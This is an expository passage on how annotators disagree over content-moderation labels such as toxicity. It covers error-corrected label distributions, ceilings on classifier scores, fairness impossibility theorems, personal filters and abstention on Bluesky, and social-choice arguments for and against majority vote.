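For a vote of six to four, the corrected majority share is *s\** = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) ≈ 0.65, so the split becomes about 65/35. The correction always increases the majority's share. The majority has more people who can slip, so slips make a vote look closer than it is.

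For this example, Gordon and colleagues instead give 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% non-primary labels. The first two are the shares above multiplied by 0.824, the probability that an answer is not a flip. Gordon and colleagues discard the non-primary labels before scoring a classifier, so the remaining labels again split about 65/35.

If the flip probability is higher than the minority's share of the vote, the formula gives a negative share, which the method sets to zero. At the dataset's average flip probability of 0.122, the method would discard the label of a lone dissenter among ten annotators and count the comment as unanimous. That is the right result if she clicked the wrong button, but it deletes a real opinion if she belongs to a small community whose members would all give the same answer every time.

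Many datasets contain no repeated questions. For these, the researchers estimate flips with a recommender system, which predicts, for example, which films someone will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. They use its error rate on its training labels as the flip probability. This works badly for people with unusual opinions, because it counts a view they hold consistently as a flip if nobody similar shares it.

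To check the method, they found 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, and took that annotator's most common answer as the primary label. They then kept one random answer per case and applied the correction. This brought the measured accuracy 27.4% closer to the accuracy on the primary labels, and another score, ROC AUC, 35.5% closer, but most of the gap remained.

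### How well a perfect majority-follower scores

To measure how much disagreement remains, Gordon and colleagues build a new test set by drawing ten labels for each comment from its corrected distribution. They then score an oracle, an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label. The oracle is always right on an ordinary test set, which treats the majority label as the ground truth, but on the new one it gets only 65% of the credit for a comment with a 65/35 split.

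They report ROC AUC for toxicity, which is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how many toxic comments a classifier catches, and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags, as the site moves the threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. In the new test set each label counts separately, so the comment with the 65/35 split appears among both the toxic and the harmless comments.

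| Task | Measure | Oracle on majority labels | Oracle on all raw labels | Oracle on estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | ROC AUC | 1.0 | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 100% | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 100% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small photographs | Accuracy | 100% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of ambiguous words | Accuracy | 100% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

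The researchers also trained a real toxicity classifier, using a popular design from a public competition. Its ROC AUC was 0.973 on majority labels and 0.726 on estimated primary labels. The paper's abstract reports a slightly smaller fall, from 0.95 to 0.73, and Gordon and colleagues repeat those figures in *Jury Learning*. The 0.95 comes from a different classifier and is the best published score on the ordinary test.

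A ROC AUC of 0.734 cannot be compared directly with the accuracies in the table. For a classifier that gives only two scores, ROC AUC is the average of its recall, which is the share of "toxic" labels it matches, and the share of "not toxic" labels it matches. The oracle's recall is 0.494, so it must match about 97% of the "not toxic" labels. Its precision, the share of labels on flagged comments that are "toxic", is 0.774. These figures imply that about 15% of the labels are "toxic" and that the oracle matches roughly 90% of all labels, almost the same share as for photographs.

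Despite that 90%, annotators disagree seriously about which comments are toxic. A classifier that never flagged anything would already match about 85% of the labels, because most comments are harmless and nearly everyone can see it. The low recall means that about half of all "toxic" judgements are about comments that most annotators consider acceptable, and a site that follows the majority will leave those comments up.

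The results for other tasks vary in quality. On adult content, the correction changes the oracle's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, so annotators seem to hold settled but different standards. The 62.6% for credibility is much less certain because it comes from 50 articles and 26 workers, with no repeated questions, and the recommender system attributes about 30% of the labels to flips. On toxicity, where both methods are available, the oracle's ROC AUC is 0.806 with the recommender system and 0.734 with the other method. A difference of that size is too small to explain the contrast between credibility and word meanings, but the exact scores depend heavily on how the researchers estimate slips.

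### Which of these scores are ceilings

Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's results as "the highest possible scores that any classifier could ever hope to achieve". For accuracy this is correct. If 65% of annotators consider a comment toxic, the decision "toxic" matches 65% of them and "not toxic" matches 35%. No other decision is available, so following the majority on every comment gives the highest accuracy overall. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, writes the lowest possible error on item *i* as

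*eᵢ* = 1 − max *pᵢ*(*y*),

where *pᵢ*(*y*) is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator gives label *y*. Averaging this over all the items gives the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve against such annotators.

Human judges face the same limit. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates that if the most likely label has a probability of 0.6, the expected accuracy is 60% for both people and machines. A score above 80% on 100 or more such items would be almost impossible.

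A classifier can, however, agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, even if it is no better than they are at judging toxicity, so the rate of agreement between annotators shouldn't be used as the ceiling. When annotators split 60/40 on a comment, two chosen at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a classifier that follows the majority will agree with 60% of them.

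A classifier can have a higher ROC AUC than the oracle. Suppose ten annotators label each of four comments, and nine call the first comment toxic, six the second, four the third and one the fourth. The oracle gives the first two comments a score of 1 and the others a score of 0. It matches 15 of the 20 "toxic" labels and 15 of the 20 "not toxic" labels, so its ROC AUC is 0.75. A second classifier scores each comment by its share of "toxic" labels, giving 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Its ROC AUC is 0.825 because it ranks the first comment above the second and the third above the fourth, while the oracle ties each pair.

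*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves that, in general, no ranking has a better ROC curve than one that orders items by their probability of a positive label. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (Lukasik, Menon and colleagues, 2025) uses the same result to study rankings learned from several annotators. The highest possible ROC AUC for the toxicity data is therefore probably above 0.734, and the trained classifier's 0.726 doesn't show that it was close to that maximum.

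But the higher score doesn't improve the decisions for anyone. With a threshold of 0.5, the two classifiers in the example flag the same two comments and match the same 30 of 40 labels. A classifier can even have a perfect ROC AUC for two groups that disagree. Suppose that group B calls toxic everything that group A does, plus another 200 comments. A ranking that puts the comments both groups object to first, then the 200, then the rest, has a ROC AUC of 1 for each group. Yet wherever the site sets its threshold, the classifier's errors on the two groups' labels will add up to at least 200.

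If two groups each object to comments that the other finds harmless, no ranking can be perfect for both. An obvious compromise is to train a model to maximise the sum of the groups' ROC AUCs. Lukasik and colleagues show that such a model can rank every comment that only one group objects to above every comment that only the other objects to, an effect they call "label dictatorship". If the AUCs are weighted equally, the model favours whichever group uses the rarer label. A developer could cause this without noticing.

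Recall and precision have no useful ceiling when taken separately, because a classifier can get a recall of 1 by flagging every comment, or a precision of 1 by flagging only comments that everybody finds toxic. The trained classifier's recall was even slightly higher than the oracle's, at 0.499 compared with 0.494.

The accuracy ceiling is real, but it is hard to estimate from a few labels. Suppose people are evenly divided about a comment, so no decision can match more than half of them. Three annotators can only split three to nothing or two to one, so the majority label will match 75% of their labels on average, and the ceiling will appear to be 75% instead of 50%. Researchers have to correct for this tendency of small samples to understate disagreement, and also for annotators' mistakes, which make disagreement look greater than it is.

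Inoshita tested how much these corrections matter on GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each. With emotions sorted into seven categories, a standard classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time. Estimates of the lowest achievable error ranged from 19.7% to 39.1%. The lowest estimate came from measuring annotator disagreement directly from the labels after removing estimated labeling mistakes, and the highest came from a method designed for small samples. The lowest would leave the classifier a lot of room to improve, but the highest must be wrong for these data because the classifier's error rate is already below it.

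The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least a third of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible. For offensive language, which is closer to toxicity, the cautious estimate of irreducible error was 13.7 percentage points of a 33.2% error rate, or about two fifths. On emotions, a larger model did no better than the best smaller one, with error rates of 38.6% and 38.2% respectively. This is consistent with a limit on accuracy but doesn't prove one, since all these models learned from the same kind of data. The only large language model in the comparison was GPT-4o-mini, which is several generations old.

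### How this differs from theorems about fairness

Better-known impossibility theorems also state that a classifier can't treat two groups equally well in every respect. They grew out of a controversy over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

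Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. For any group, four quantities obey the equation

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, and PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. In her data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose PPV is 60% and FNR is 30% for both groups. The equation then gives an FPR of 49% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't have the same PPV, FPR and FNR for both.

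Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions. A score must mean the same chance of reoffending in both groups, so that 0.7 means 70% in each. Reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must non-reoffenders. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the same share of each group reoffends (equal base rates).

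Neither exception helps when the groups dispute the labels. Both theorems assume that each person has one correct label, such as "reoffended", and that the groups are the people being judged. A perfect predictor would then make no errors on either group. In a dispute over toxicity, the groups are the people judging the comments, and a perfect predictor of group A's labels is wrong about every comment that group B labels differently. Equal base rates don't help either. For example, if each group calls 150 out of 1,000 comments toxic, but only 50 of these are the same comments, the groups dispute 200 comments.

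Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved an inequality that looks almost identical to the one for disputed labels. If a classifier gives positive decisions to two groups at the same rate, a condition called demographic parity, the groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the error rates must total at least 12 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 6% or more. This limit exists only because of the parity requirement, and a developer who drops the requirement may be able to serve both groups without error. The proof about disputed labels doesn't rely on a fairness requirement, so developers can't avoid its limit this way.

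The two kinds of conflict can affect the same classifier. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues distinguish between how many comments a site should remove from different groups of users and who should help decide what it removes. A site might remove harmless comments by black users more often than those by white users, which would be unfair by the standard of equal error rates. To measure that, someone has to judge which comments were harmless, and the site's users may disagree.

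Chouldechova admits that her data include only the crimes that the authorities discovered. In the national statistics she cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people labeled as not reoffending probably did reoffend. Better records would correct those labels, but they would not settle a dispute between people who read the same comment and apply different standards to it.

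### Why learning theory does not contradict the result

Some results in learning theory seem to contradict the proof. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, describe an algorithm that learns a single predictor for many groups, even if the groups overlap. For every group, the predictor's loss is not much larger than the lowest loss that any predictor in a chosen benchmark class achieves for that group.

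Rothblum and Yona's result doesn't contradict this, because "group" there means a set of the items or people that the predictor classifies. One group might be comments about football and another comments about religion. If the best rule differs between them, a single predictor can check the topic and apply the right one. Overlapping groups make this harder, since a comment may concern both topics. But the comment has the same probability of a "toxic" label whichever group it is counted in, so the best prediction for it is the same in both. The result covers measures of loss with this property, including ordinary error rates. For other measures, such as the average of the false positive and false negative rates, a single predictor that does best for every group may not exist.

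Groups of annotators are different because they disagree about the same comment. A predictor that sees only the comment has no feature identifying which group it is serving, so it can't switch from one group's rule to another's.

The guarantee is also relative. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) explains that such methods compare the predictor's performance on each group with that of the best predictor for that group in the benchmark class, and that no single predictor in the class has to be best for every group. If annotators split 60/40 over every comment about religion, the lowest possible error rate on those comments is 40%. A predictor with a 41% error rate would be within one percentage point of that minimum and would still disagree with about two in five of the annotators' labels.

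A developer could include annotators in the theory by treating each pair of comment and reader as a separate item. One predictor could then have a low error rate for both A and B, but only by giving them different answers about the same comment.

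## Whether personal filters, graded scores or abstention avoid the choice

A site can hide a comment from some readers and show it to others. The proof then no longer applies, because it assumes one decision for everybody. In the earlier example, groups A and B disagree on 200 of 1,000 comments, so if both get the same decisions, their errors add up to at least 200. If each reader's feed follows their own group's labels, both groups' errors can fall to zero.

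### Filters that readers set for themselves

Bluesky, a social network with tens of millions of users, works partly in this way. Services called labelers attach labels such as "rude" or "graphic-media" to posts, and each reader's settings determine whether the app hides a labelled post, covers it with a warning or shows it. By default, the app hides posts that the company's own labeler marks "rude" and puts a warning on those it marks "intolerant" (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*).

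Readers can also subscribe to labelers that other people run. Blacksky, a community of Black users on the same underlying network, has one with labels for anti-Black harassment. It recently added a label for "digital blackface", which includes non-Black people using pictures of Black people to express their own feelings. Members vote on new labels through a tool called the People's Assembly (Lauwerends, 2026, *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety*). Blacksky notes that its labeler can't delete anything from the network, so people outside the community still see the posts that its members hide.

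These filters are only partly personal, because readers choose what happens to rude posts but somebody else decides which posts are rude, and that decision is the same for everyone who uses the label. If two readers both hide "rude" posts but disagree about what counts as rude, the proof applies to the label just as it would to a removal. Singh and colleagues checked 1,000 of Bluesky's labels by judging for themselves whether each post was unsafe. They agreed with every label for explicit sexual images, but with only 67% of the "intolerant" labels and 51% of the "rude" ones. Part of the disagreement comes from missing context, since nearly all the "rude" posts were replies and the researchers read them without the rest of the thread.

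The default settings also apply the same decision to every reader who never changes them, so the author of a "rude" post loses all those readers at once. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, points out that people who use Bluesky's own app can't fully opt out of its defaults, although another app could have different rules.

For *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 social media users while they tried word filters, an on-off switch and sliders for toxicity on a simulated feed. Many hesitated to filter strictly because they might miss something important. One woman who had received rape threats wanted to keep seeing threats, since they could warn her of danger offline. Others disliked the work of listing every offensive word, and one felt very uncomfortable typing a racial slur into a filter. The interviewees also found "toxicity"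 too vague to set a level for, and one couldn't see why the slider ranked one insult as worse than another.

Jhaver and colleagues filled the simulated feed with comments from Kumar and colleagues' dataset, but kept only those whose five ratings lay within one point of each other. The interviewees therefore never tried the filters on seriously disputed comments, where filters can help most and a common scale of toxicity is least likely to suit everyone. Jhaver and colleagues also cite a survey of 983 American adults in which 52.4% preferred a personal setting to platform-wide moderation for hate speech. Because that majority is so small, a site that switches to personal filters will disappoint many of its users.

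Sokoto et al. (2026), in *Open or Blocked Skies?*, mapped blocking among 34 million Bluesky users and found that blocks outnumber official takedowns by several orders of magnitude and affect the visibility of more than 90% of the network's content. Many users delegate the decision about whom to block by subscribing to blocklists that other people maintain. Blocking did not make the blocked accounts less active or popular.

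A developer building personal filters needs an error measure that accounts for who is reading. Jiang, Ustun and Hullman (2024), in *Learning from Personal Preferences*, propose "personalized error metrics", which require a system to perform well across a varied population of users. They also describe a way to train an ensemble of models, each specialised for one segment of that population.

Suppose 90% of a site's readers belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the classifier follows A on all 200 disputed comments. The error rate averaged across readers is only 2%, but it is 20% for everyone in B. Measuring each reader's error separately reveals this gap, and a second model trained for B could remove it.

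However, the site would have to know which readers belong to B, and it may know nothing about a first-time visitor. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2024) addresses the same difficulty for language models. Its method trains a separate model for each type of user. When a user's type is unknown, it combines the models by "min-max regret", which minimizes the largest loss any group suffers compared with having its own model. This rule may be fair, but a site that uses it is still choosing between groups.

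### Harm that a filter leaves in place

A personal filter gives group A what it wants if the group's label means "I don't want to see this", but not if it means "nobody should see this". *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of how disabled people use such tools against ableist abuse, observes that a personal filter changes only the user's own view. If a post publishes a woman's home address, hiding the post from her still lets strangers see the address, and they might turn up there.

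Suppose A's members would prefer not to see 150 of the 200 disputed comments, but want the other 50 taken down for everyone because those comments endanger or defame people. B's members want to be able to read all 200. Personal filters can satisfy both groups on the first 150. The site must still go against one group on each of the other 50, so the minimum number of combined errors falls from 200 to 50. Those 50 are likely to be the comments people care most about.

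Bluesky uses both personal filters and removal for everyone. In its transparency report for 2025, Bluesky (2026) counts 16.49 million labels, most of which let readers decide what to see, and 2.45 million takedowns, which apply to all readers. For disrespectful posts, it applied 295,000 "rude" labels and carried out 32,000 takedowns. Someone had to decide which posts were bad enough to take down, and readers couldn't reverse those decisions in their settings. Everyone Jhaver and colleagues interviewed agreed that a site should remove the worst content, such as calls to violence, for all users. But people who agree on that principle can still disagree about whether a particular joke is a call to violence.

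### Graded scores

A classifier can also report how people disagree instead of giving a verdict. To train one, a developer replaces each post's single label with a soft label. If two of three annotators call a post hate speech and the third calls it offensive, the soft label *q* is 0.67 for hate speech, 0.33 for offensive and 0 for normal. The algorithm then adjusts the classifier's predicted shares, *p*, to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

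KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. The divergence is zero if *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so a perfect classifier would reproduce the annotators' split.

If the site only displays the score, users don't have to disagree with it, because even people who find the post harmless can accept that two thirds of annotators consider it hate speech. But an accurate overall score may still misrepresent every group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose a certain answer. A model that swaps the two figures is wrong about both groups but still predicts the overall share of 50% correctly.

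Once the site has to act on the score, it needs a threshold, and the threshold favours one side. Bluesky's published rules for images work like this. A commercial classifier scores each image, and a score of 0.96 or more for self-harm triggers the "self-harm" label, so an image with a score of 0.95 gets the same treatment as one with a score of 0.05. (Bluesky may have changed its rules since it published them in 2024.)

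Singh and colleagues found 36 unlabelled images that their annotators considered unsafe, and 22 of these had relevant scores between 0.55 and the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many of the 22, but it would also have labelled other images that people consider harmless. These scores measure the classifier's confidence, not the share of people who object, but a threshold on that share would involve the same trade-off.

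Graded actions are more promising than graded scores. Suppose that showing a comment causes group A one unit of annoyance, hiding it causes group B one unit, and putting it behind a warning causes each group 0.3 units. The warning matches neither group's label, so under the proof's definition it contradicts both, yet it reduces the total annoyance from 1 to 0.6. It helps because, contrary to the proof's assumption, a decision can partly satisfy a group without matching its label. The site still has to judge whether a unit of A's annoyance is as bad as a unit of B's.

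In October 2025 Bluesky began putting replies it had identified as toxic or made in bad faith behind an extra click, except when they came from accounts the reader follows. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%. This suggests that readers saw far fewer replies they objected to, although people also can't report replies they never open. The figure doesn't measure how people felt about having their own replies hidden.

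### What richer labels changed on disputed posts

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested whether training on more than the majority label helps with disputed posts. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. At least one worker dissented on 48.7% of the training posts. The researchers trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older and fairly small language model. The first learned from majority labels and the second from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make a prediction.

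| Training | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | Average confidence in boundary errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 0.648 |
| One output per annotator, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 0.495 |

The last column covers mistakes on posts that some annotators labeled hate speech and others labeled offensive. These posts made up 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set.

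Soft labels brought no significant gain on any kind of disputed post. This is unsurprising, because even a classifier that perfectly learned the share of annotators behind each label would choose the majority's label if it had to give only one. Averaging the outputs for 106 annotators has a similar effect. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that it merges the votes again and can remove minority views that the individual outputs have learned. They did not test giving chosen groups of annotators more weight, because HateXplain doesn't record who the annotators were.

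They report that roughly 70% of the predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label and about 30% matched a dissenting annotator. The 70% is probably too high. If accuracy means agreement with the majority label, as it normally does, only 55% to 58% of these predictions matched the majority, and another 11% to 15% matched none of the three annotators. Under that definition, the drop to 54.5% could mean that the classifier sided with the minority more often, because those predictions count as errors.

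With three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could also come from one person's mistake. Muhumuza and colleagues checked this by comparing the words annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. Of the pairs split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words. Most of them seem to have noticed the same things in the post but applied different thresholds for hate speech.

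The richer labels did lower the classifiers' confidence in their wrong predictions. This could help a site identify disputed posts and pass them to human reviewers, which is one of the changes Muhumuza and colleagues recommend.

### Declining to decide

Suppose a classifier can predict exactly what share of readers would call each comment toxic, and it acts only if at least 80% of readers would agree with the decision. It refers the rest of the comments to a moderator. The last three columns of the table show the number of comments on which the outcome contradicts the average reader's label.

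| Comments | Readers who say "toxic" | Classifier | If it followed the majority instead of declining | If declined comments stay up | If declined comments stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0% | Shows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 90% | Hides | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 70% | Declines | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| 100 | 45% | Declines | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| **1,000** | | | **115** | **195** | **125** |

The classifier's labels differ from the average reader's on only ten of the 700 comments it classifies, so the developer could advertise 98.6% agreement. But the other 300 comments are still either visible or hidden while they wait for a moderator. If they stay up, the average reader disagrees with 195 outcomes in total, compared with 115 if the classifier had followed the majority. Leaving a comment up during the wait is a decision in favour of the people who find it harmless.

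That wait can be long on Bluesky, where people apply all the "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" labels. Singh and colleagues found that half the "rude" labels arrived more than 8.4 days after the post, and half the "intolerant" ones more than 13 days after. These delays include the time before anyone reported the post. Many posts never reach a moderator. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 17 harmful in ways that Bluesky relies on people to label, and none had a label.

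The 80% rule also does not protect a small group. If 10% of readers always object to a kind of comment that the rest accept, agreement stays at 90% and the classifier never declines. The minority is overruled every time, as it would be under a majority vote. Abstention can catch conflicts between large groups, but a developer who wants to protect a smaller one has to look at its labels separately.

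A stricter rule would refer more comments to human reviewers, who can handle only so many. In HateXplain, a single dissenter among three annotators brings agreement down to 67%, so under the 80% rule the classifier would decline to label nearly half the training posts. Ordinary posts are much less contentious than those in a hate speech dataset, but Bluesky's users wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025. Referring 1% of those would mean about 14 million reviews, more than the 9.97 million reports users submitted that year.

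Unlike a classifier that sees only the comment, a moderator can read the thread around it. When she reviews the comment about "a weirdo making memes online", she may discover that the author and the target are old friends. If the annotators disagreed because they lacked that information, her review settles the matter. If people who know the whole story still disagree, any verdict she gives will contradict some of them, as the classifier's would have.

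Bluesky acknowledges that some posts draw many reports from people with "genuinely different perspectives" on whether the posts break the rules. It tells moderators to apply its guidelines regardless of the number of reports. Whoever wrote the guidelines then chooses between the groups. If the guidelines are vague, whichever moderator is on duty chooses.

### Decisions that still bind everyone

Personal filters can give two readers different feeds, but an account suspension applies to every reader. Bluesky temporarily suspended accounts 13,192 times in 2025. Since October 2026, an inbox in its app has shown users the strikes against them and let them appeal against most decisions (Rodericks, 2026, *Introducing the moderation inbox*). But a reader who thinks someone else's suspension was unjust has no setting that restores the account. Demonetisation also requires a single decision, because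 an author either can earn advertising money or can't.

Some decisions apply to everyone in a country. Bluesky runs separate labelers to comply with the laws of particular countries, and people who connect from those countries can't change the settings. Singh and colleagues counted 115 labels from the labelers for Germany, Turkey and Brazil, nearly all of which hid a post or an account.

Smaller communities can make shared decisions less painful because people with similar standards can gather in one place. AT Protocol's *Moderation in Spaces*, a November 2026 post on the technical standard behind Bluesky and Blacksky, describes groups that create their own labels and choose their own moderators. An authority within each group can remove posts or expel members. Members who disagree about a removal are in the same position as A and B, except that they dispute a smaller share of comments and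 can leave more easily. The same is true of whole apps, because Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* apply only to Bluesky itself and other apps on the standard set their own terms. But leaving doesn't help the target of a post if the post's readers stay.

A site has to choose between groups when it takes a post down for everyone, bans its author or cuts off the author's income. It also has to choose when it leaves up a post that harms people even if they don't look at it. If a decision affects only what each reader sees, the site can leave most of it to readers, but it must still decide what the labels mean and what the default settings are.

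## Majority vote and other rules for settling a conflict of labels

When a decision has to apply to everyone, most developers settle conflicting labels by majority vote. Political theorists and economists have studied this rule since the eighteenth century, and much of their work applies to labels, because choosing between "toxic" and "not toxic" is a vote between two options.

### The case for majority vote

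May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority vote is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets them out, and for labels they amount to this:

- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
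- **Anonymity.** The result doesn't depend on who cast which vote.
- **Neutrality.** If everyone reversed their vote, the result would reverse too.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If someone switches to "toxic", the result never moves towards "not toxic", and a tie becomes "toxic".

An example with five annotators shows why. Anonymity means that only the count matters. Suppose that three votes for "toxic" and two against produced "not toxic". Neutrality would then require two votes for and three against to produce "toxic". If one of those three opponents switched to "toxic", the count would be three to two and the result would change to "not toxic", even though "toxic" had gained a vote. That would violate positive responsiveness. A tie at three to two fails as well, because neutrality would make two to three a tie, and positive responsiveness would require the same switch to break it in favor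 of "toxic". So three votes to two must produce "toxic".

Anyone who prefers another rule therefore has to give up at least one of the conditions. For toxicity, neutrality is the easiest to give up. A site's operators may think it worse to silence someone wrongly than to publish an insult, and so require four votes out of five before removing anything. Courts make a similar choice when they presume a defendant innocent.

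Anonymity has more appeal, but it treats annotators equally, and they may be quite unlike the site's users. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites research which found that majority labels match the opinions of White annotators better than those of Black annotators, because typical annotation pools contain few Black people. A developer can correct for this by weighting each group's votes by its share of the site's users. This treats users equally, but the outcome is still a majority vote.

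Another argument for majority vote is that, under some assumptions, it gives people the outcome they want most often on average. Suppose five readers vote on every comment, and each is as likely to want it removed as to want it kept, whatever the others want. Under majority vote, a reader gets her way whenever at least two of the other four agree with her, which happens 69% of the time. If one reader decided everything, he would always get his way and the others would get theirs half the time, an average of 60%. If removal required all five votes, the average would be 53%. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved a result of the political scientist Douglas Rae, that majority vote is the best rule in this situation. Straffin (1977), in *Majority rule and general decision rules*, showed that majority vote makes a committee as responsive as possible to its members on average,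 and is the only rule that does so when the number of members is odd.

The majority's choice always leaves the fewest people on the losing side, whatever the probabilities. The conclusion that majority vote is also best for each individual depends on the even odds, and someone who has lost most of the votes so far has little reason to believe in them. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, found that when voters' preferences are correlated, another rule can be better for every voter. They still assume that nobody knows beforehand which side they will be on, but members of a community that other users often insult may know this very well.

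The Rae-Taylor result also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) showed that if a wrong decision harms some people more than others, total welfare is highest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. The five-point ratings in Kumar and colleagues' study can't supply those weights, because participants didn't have to say how much a comment's removal would matter to them. Someone can rate a comment "extremely toxic" without caring much whether it stays up.

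The oldest argument for majority vote comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 treated voting as a way to find the truth. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote of five is right 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, those figures fall to 32% and 2%. Condorcet's theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that voters' errors are independent.

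If Ada and Ben's disagreement over the meme comment is faultless, there is no correct answer and the theorem does not apply. When there is a correct answer, the problem is usually that the annotators' errors are not independent. Even when annotators work alone, their errors can have common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared outlook (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Fleisig, Abebe and Klein describe an experiment in which annotators were less likely to find a text in African-American English offensive if they knew its dialect. The members of a panel that doesn't know the dialect may all misread such a comment in the same way, and a panel of 101 recruited in the same way would probably do no better than a panel of five.

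The theorem is hard to repair by applying it only to comments that share the misleading feature. Once everyone's ignorance of the dialect is held fixed, the remaining errors may well be independent. But annotators may be wrong more often than right on these comments, and if they are, adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

### Groups that nearly always lose

Suppose three groups of equal size disagree about how to label 200 comments, and the members within each group all agree. Group A stands alone against B and C on 160 comments, B stands alone on 20, and C stands alone on 20. Majority vote overrules A 160 times and the other two groups 20 times each. It still meets May's four conditions on every comment, because those conditions apply to one decision at a time and don't depend on how often the same people lose.

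That makes A a persistent minority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy distinguishes this from the tyranny of the majority, because the majority may sincerely want to treat the minority well but never agree with it about what good treatment is. The entry bases its objection to this situation on the work of Thomas Christiano, for whom majority voting is justified because it publicly treats people as equals. People are biased towards their own interests and understand other people's poorly, so everyone needs some power to correct everyone else's mistakes. A group that always loses doesn't have that power, so on Christiano's view the vote no longer treats its members as equals and loses its authority over them.

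*Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) makes a related argument about power. Each member of A has one vote, like everyone else, but members of B and C also benefit from many other people wanting the same things they do. The paper concludes that political equality sometimes requires unequal procedures, such as federalism.

Defenders of majority vote can answer that any other rule gives someone more than an equal say. Peter Singer argues that people who disagree about shared arrangements are each, in effect, claiming to be dictator, and that an equal vote is a fair compromise between those claims. If group A gets its way on a comment where groups B and C both disagree, the opinion of one person in A counts for more than the opinions of two people outside it.

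That reply works against giving A permanent extra votes, but it doesn't favor majority vote over every other rule. A site could instead decide each comment by drawing one of the three groups at random, each with the same chance. On average, A would then get 120 errors, and B and C about 73 each. May's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only rules that always give the same result for the same votes. But the total would rise from 200 errors to about 267, and two people who post the same insult could get different verdicts purely because of the draw.

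Another reply is that some minorities deserve to lose. People who enjoy racist jokes are a persistent minority on most sites, and how often they are outvoted is no evidence of injustice. *When Should the Majority Rule?* warns against treating every check on majorities as equally valuable, because some protect minority rights while others entrench powerful minorities and distort political competition. So A can't establish a complaint just by counting the votes it lost. It needs to show that something important to its members is at stake in those 160 comments, and that B and C are likely to misjudge it.

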